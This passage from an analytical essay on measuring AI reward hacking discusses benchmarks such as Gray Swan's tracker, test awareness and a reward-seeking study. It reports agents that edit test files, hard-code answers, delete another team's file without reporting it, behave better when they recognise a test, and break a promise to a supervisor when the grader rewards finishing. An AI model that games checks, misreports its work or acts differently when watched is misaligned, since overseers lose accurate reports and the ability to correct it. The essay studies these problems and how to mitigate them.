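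Rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences. In a comment on the companion post, the user nostalgebraist argued that a score is useful for safetywashing only if it rises a lot with capability. If the best and worst models differ by half a point, nobody will advertise the gain, even if the correlation is perfect. Ren and colleagues consider both slope and correlation for some benchmarks, but papers that follow their method should report both.

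Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so a positive correlation between safety scores and capability could come from the safety training. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because TruthfulQA had a correlation of 69.7% with capability even among base models, which have had little or no safety training. For chat models, it is still hard to separate the effect of capability from that of safety training. Adjusting for capability doesn't solve this, because safety training can itself change capability, which creates the bias described under comparing methods at equal capability.

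Related models aren't independent data points, and this objection affects the numbers most. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and some are derived directly from others, so the correlations are more uncertain than they would be with independent models. Even if all 26 chat models were independent, a correlation of 40% would have a 95% interval of roughly 0% to 70%, so the boundary between low and high correlations is unclear. A correlation of 81% would have an interval of roughly 60% to 90%, so the highest results are fairly secure.

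Ren and colleagues tried to limit this problem by including many model families. Wang and colleagues tested for it by removing one organisation's models at a time. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm ranged from −0.22 to +0.39, so its sign depended on which developers' models were included.

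## When the raw hack rate is the right number

Comparing models at equal capability helps researchers find out why one hacks less than another. But a company that uses a model has to deal with every hack the model commits, whatever the reason, so it usually needs the raw hack rate.

### Expected harm

Suppose a company gives a model $N$ tasks. Let $h_k$ be the share of tasks on which the model commits hacks of type $k$, and $c_k$ the average cost of one such hack. The expected harm is

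$$N\sum_k h_k\,c_k,$$

or volume times rate times severity, added up over the types of hack.

The company also loses time when a model fails openly, for instance by reporting that it couldn't fix a bug. In the invented example below, a weaker and a stronger model each attempt 1,000 tasks, and an engineer loses one hour to each open failure.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions | 600 | 800 |
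| Hacks | 10 | 50 |
| Open failures | 390 | 150 |
| Hours lost if a hack costs 20 hours | 590 | 1,150 |
| Hours lost if a hack costs 3 hours | 420 | 300 |

If hacks reach customers and take 20 hours to fix, the weaker model is the better choice, even though it solves 200 fewer tasks. If a reviewer catches the hacks and each takes only 3 hours to fix, the weaker model's extra failures take more time to deal with than the hacks it avoids. The weaker model has 240 more failures and 40 fewer hacks, so the two models break even when a hack takes 240/40 = 6 times as long to deal with as a failure.

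Adjusting the hack rates for capability would make the comparison less useful here, because the company can't buy a version of the weaker model that is as capable as the stronger one.

### When the conditions change

A matched comparison tests whether a method changes a model's disposition to hack, but the raw rate is the right number for estimating how many hacks to expect. That estimate holds only while the tasks and the available exploits stay roughly the same.

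In the earlier example about willingness and skill, two mitigated models both hacked on 6.4% of tasks, one because it was less willing to hack and the other because it rarely managed to. A software update might leave an exploit in plain view, so that both models could carry it out 62.5% of the time. The less willing model would still hack on 6.4% of tasks, but the other would hack on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.625 = 40%. A company that expects its systems to change therefore has a practical reason to care about a model's willingness to hack as well as its raw hack rate.

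Hacks can also spread when agents share their work, which makes it misleading to multiply a single-agent hack rate by volume. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and finds that agents who rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. At those rates, about 20 of 1,000 agents would cheat if none had a cheating neighbour, but about 62 would if 100 of them did.

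### Severity

Severity is harder to measure than frequency, and it can matter more. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. A language model rated 40.7% of them negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe. If a minor incident wasted 1 hour, a significant one 20 and a severe one 500, the severe incidents would account for about 82% of the total time lost.

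These are unverified user reports, and only 6.0% are labeled "reward hacking", so the shares are a rough guide at best. They also don't measure how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. But they show how a model with fewer hacks could still cause more harm.

A low hack rate on ordinary tasks may not carry over to rare, serious actions. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two predecessors. Companies should therefore look for separate tests of the actions that would hurt them most.

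### Gray Swan's tests of released models

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

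| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

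Gray Swan defines cheating broadly to cover tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

For a company whose work resembles these scenarios, the largest differences are a good reason to prefer one model over another. Smaller differences are less certain because the intervals can be wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

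The average also gives every scenario equal weight. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, but a company that used it only for that kind of task would see it cheat every time. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so companies can weight them to match their own work.

Other tests gave different results. On the Reward Hacking Benchmark, Thaman found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 earlier models. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026 and that all five cheated. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, concluded in September that models were increasingly cheating on tests. The December figures don't contradict this, since they come from newer models and different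 tasks.

We can't tell from the results why the newest models cheat less. The rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, but a new release usually changes both the model's capability and its training. Either change could have lowered the rate, and Gray Swan has no models that differ in only one of these.

### Awareness of being tested

A third possibility is that newer models are better at recognising tests. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's safety report found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest rate, knew when it was being evaluated.

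A small experiment by the LessWrong user peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, shows how much this could matter. In a task with a tempting shortcut, peralice added one line to the prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

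This result comes from one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If the result is typical, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could underestimate its cheating in real use by a factor of about five. Even without the added line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1, so awareness of an explicit test isn't the whole explanation.

Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30% on peralice's unfinished benchmark, although Gray Swan's test gave them the same score. Even a comparison of two models from one developer can depend heavily on the choice of scenarios.

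A benchmark rate is only a forecast of the rate a company will see. The best evidence of that rate is a random sample of the model's real work. If reviewers check 299 completed tasks from such a sample and find no hacks, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, provided the reviewers would have noticed every hack.

### The reward-seeking paper

A model may also behave well in a test because it expects the test to reward good behaviour. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI published a way to measure this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes its grader rewards.

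They measure it by changing those beliefs:

1. They generate thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts that describe what the grader prefers and what someone else, such as the user or the developer, prefers.
2. They train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers a feature $f$, such as double quotation marks in code, and the other party prefers the opposite. A second copy gets the reverse.
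3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each uses the feature.

If the first copy uses $f$ at a rate of $R_1$ and the second at a rate of $R_2$, the difference $R_1 - R_2$ measures the grader's influence. A positive difference means the model favours the grader's preference. The grader and the users must disagree because a model given only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too. The researchers don't state the preferences in the prompt, since a capable model might recognise the test.

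They applied this to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. This does not by itself show that the preference for the grader grew. A model with a constant preference would also show a growing gap if later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, and the other gaps could stay near zero. Højmark and colleagues checked this and several other explanations and concluded that none adequately accounted for the rise.

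They then applied the method to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

An ordinary test that made it clear that honesty was preferred might have measured the 9% and missed the 87%. The 9% alone would make the late checkpoint look more honest than the early one.

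Training on reward hacking also increased the gap. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader on a coding-style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after another group had trained it to hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. But hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult tests without ever reasoning about its grader.

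The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. The method also had trouble with a model the researchers had trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. Changes between checkpoints are therefore more trustworthy than the size of any one gap. The results also do not show how the released o3 behaves, because OpenAI trained it further, but they give a concrete reason to doubt that a low hack rate in a test will hold where the model expects no one to check.

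### Escalation channels

Companies can also reduce hacking without retraining a model. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave coding agents a tool for reporting flaws in a task to an independent authority. The study used nine programming problems whose tests rejected some valid solutions or contained errors. An agent could fail with a correct solution, which increased the incentive to cheat.

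Eight models attempted each problem five times under each set-up, for 360 attempts per set-up. An attempt counted as a hack if the agent hard-coded an answer or edited the test files.

| Set-up | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 23.6% |
| One sentence against hacking in the prompt | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| Written policy against hacking only | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

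The intervention doesn't change the model, so it can't impair learning. Task completion still needs to be checked, because an agent might file a report instead of solving the problem. Gomez used separate programs to judge the solutions because the original tests were unreliable. The solve rate was 50.6% with no intervention and 52.5% with the tool and policy together, a difference of +1.9 points (95% interval −5.4 to +9.2).

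Gomez describes this as no detectable loss, but the interval doesn't rule out a drop of 5 points. The trade still looks good. Assuming no attempt counted as both a hack and a solution, hacks fell by 18.3 points and open failures rose by 16.4, so the combination is a net improvement if a hack is at least 0.9 times as bad as an open failure. If the solve rate had fallen by 5.4 points, that threshold would be 1.3.

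Individual models differed widely from the average. Six of the eight stopped hacking completely. All 19 remaining hacks came from two Gemini models, whose combined hack rate fell from 40% to about 21%. Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked slightly more with either the tool or the policy alone than with neither, but with only 45 attempts per set-up, this could be chance. A company should test the intervention on the model it plans to use.

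The 23.6% starting rate isn't typical of frontier models, because Gomez left out six others that hacked too rarely. All the problems used to test the tool had real defects, so the study can't show how often agents would file needless reports about sound tasks. Staff would have to read those reports, and that work could become the tool's main drawback.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and also found mixed effects from instructions alone. Increasingly strict warnings cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but cheating rose in four models. Some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web for solutions to probing the test infrastructure, which could be worse for a company even at a lower rate.

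### The dispute over incentives

Developers have commercial reasons to reduce reward hacking. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that hacking makes AI systems less useful and reliable, as well as less safe. A mitigation that doesn't reduce capability is the easiest kind to adopt, because a developer doesn't have to accept a worse product than its competitors. This is the practical reason to measure capability alongside hacking.

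The same property worries some safety researchers. A 2025 post, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, describes hacking as one of the bottlenecks in scaling reinforcement learning, so removing it could speed up AI progress in general. If Højmark and colleagues are right that more reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking, a mitigation could indirectly contribute to the problem it was meant to solve. This is speculative, since their evidence comes from one training run.

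If developers would soon find the same fix themselves, outside researchers speed up progress less, but they also add less safety. The post still favours more safety work on reward hacking, partly because developers in a hurry might settle for quick fixes that remove only the visible hacks.

That argument seems strongest for mitigations that also prevent hacks the monitor can't detect. Developers already have good reasons to stop hacks that annoy customers or spoil training runs, but less commercial reason to stop hacks that nobody notices. Safety researchers can probably contribute more by working on those, even if their methods also make models somewhat more capable.
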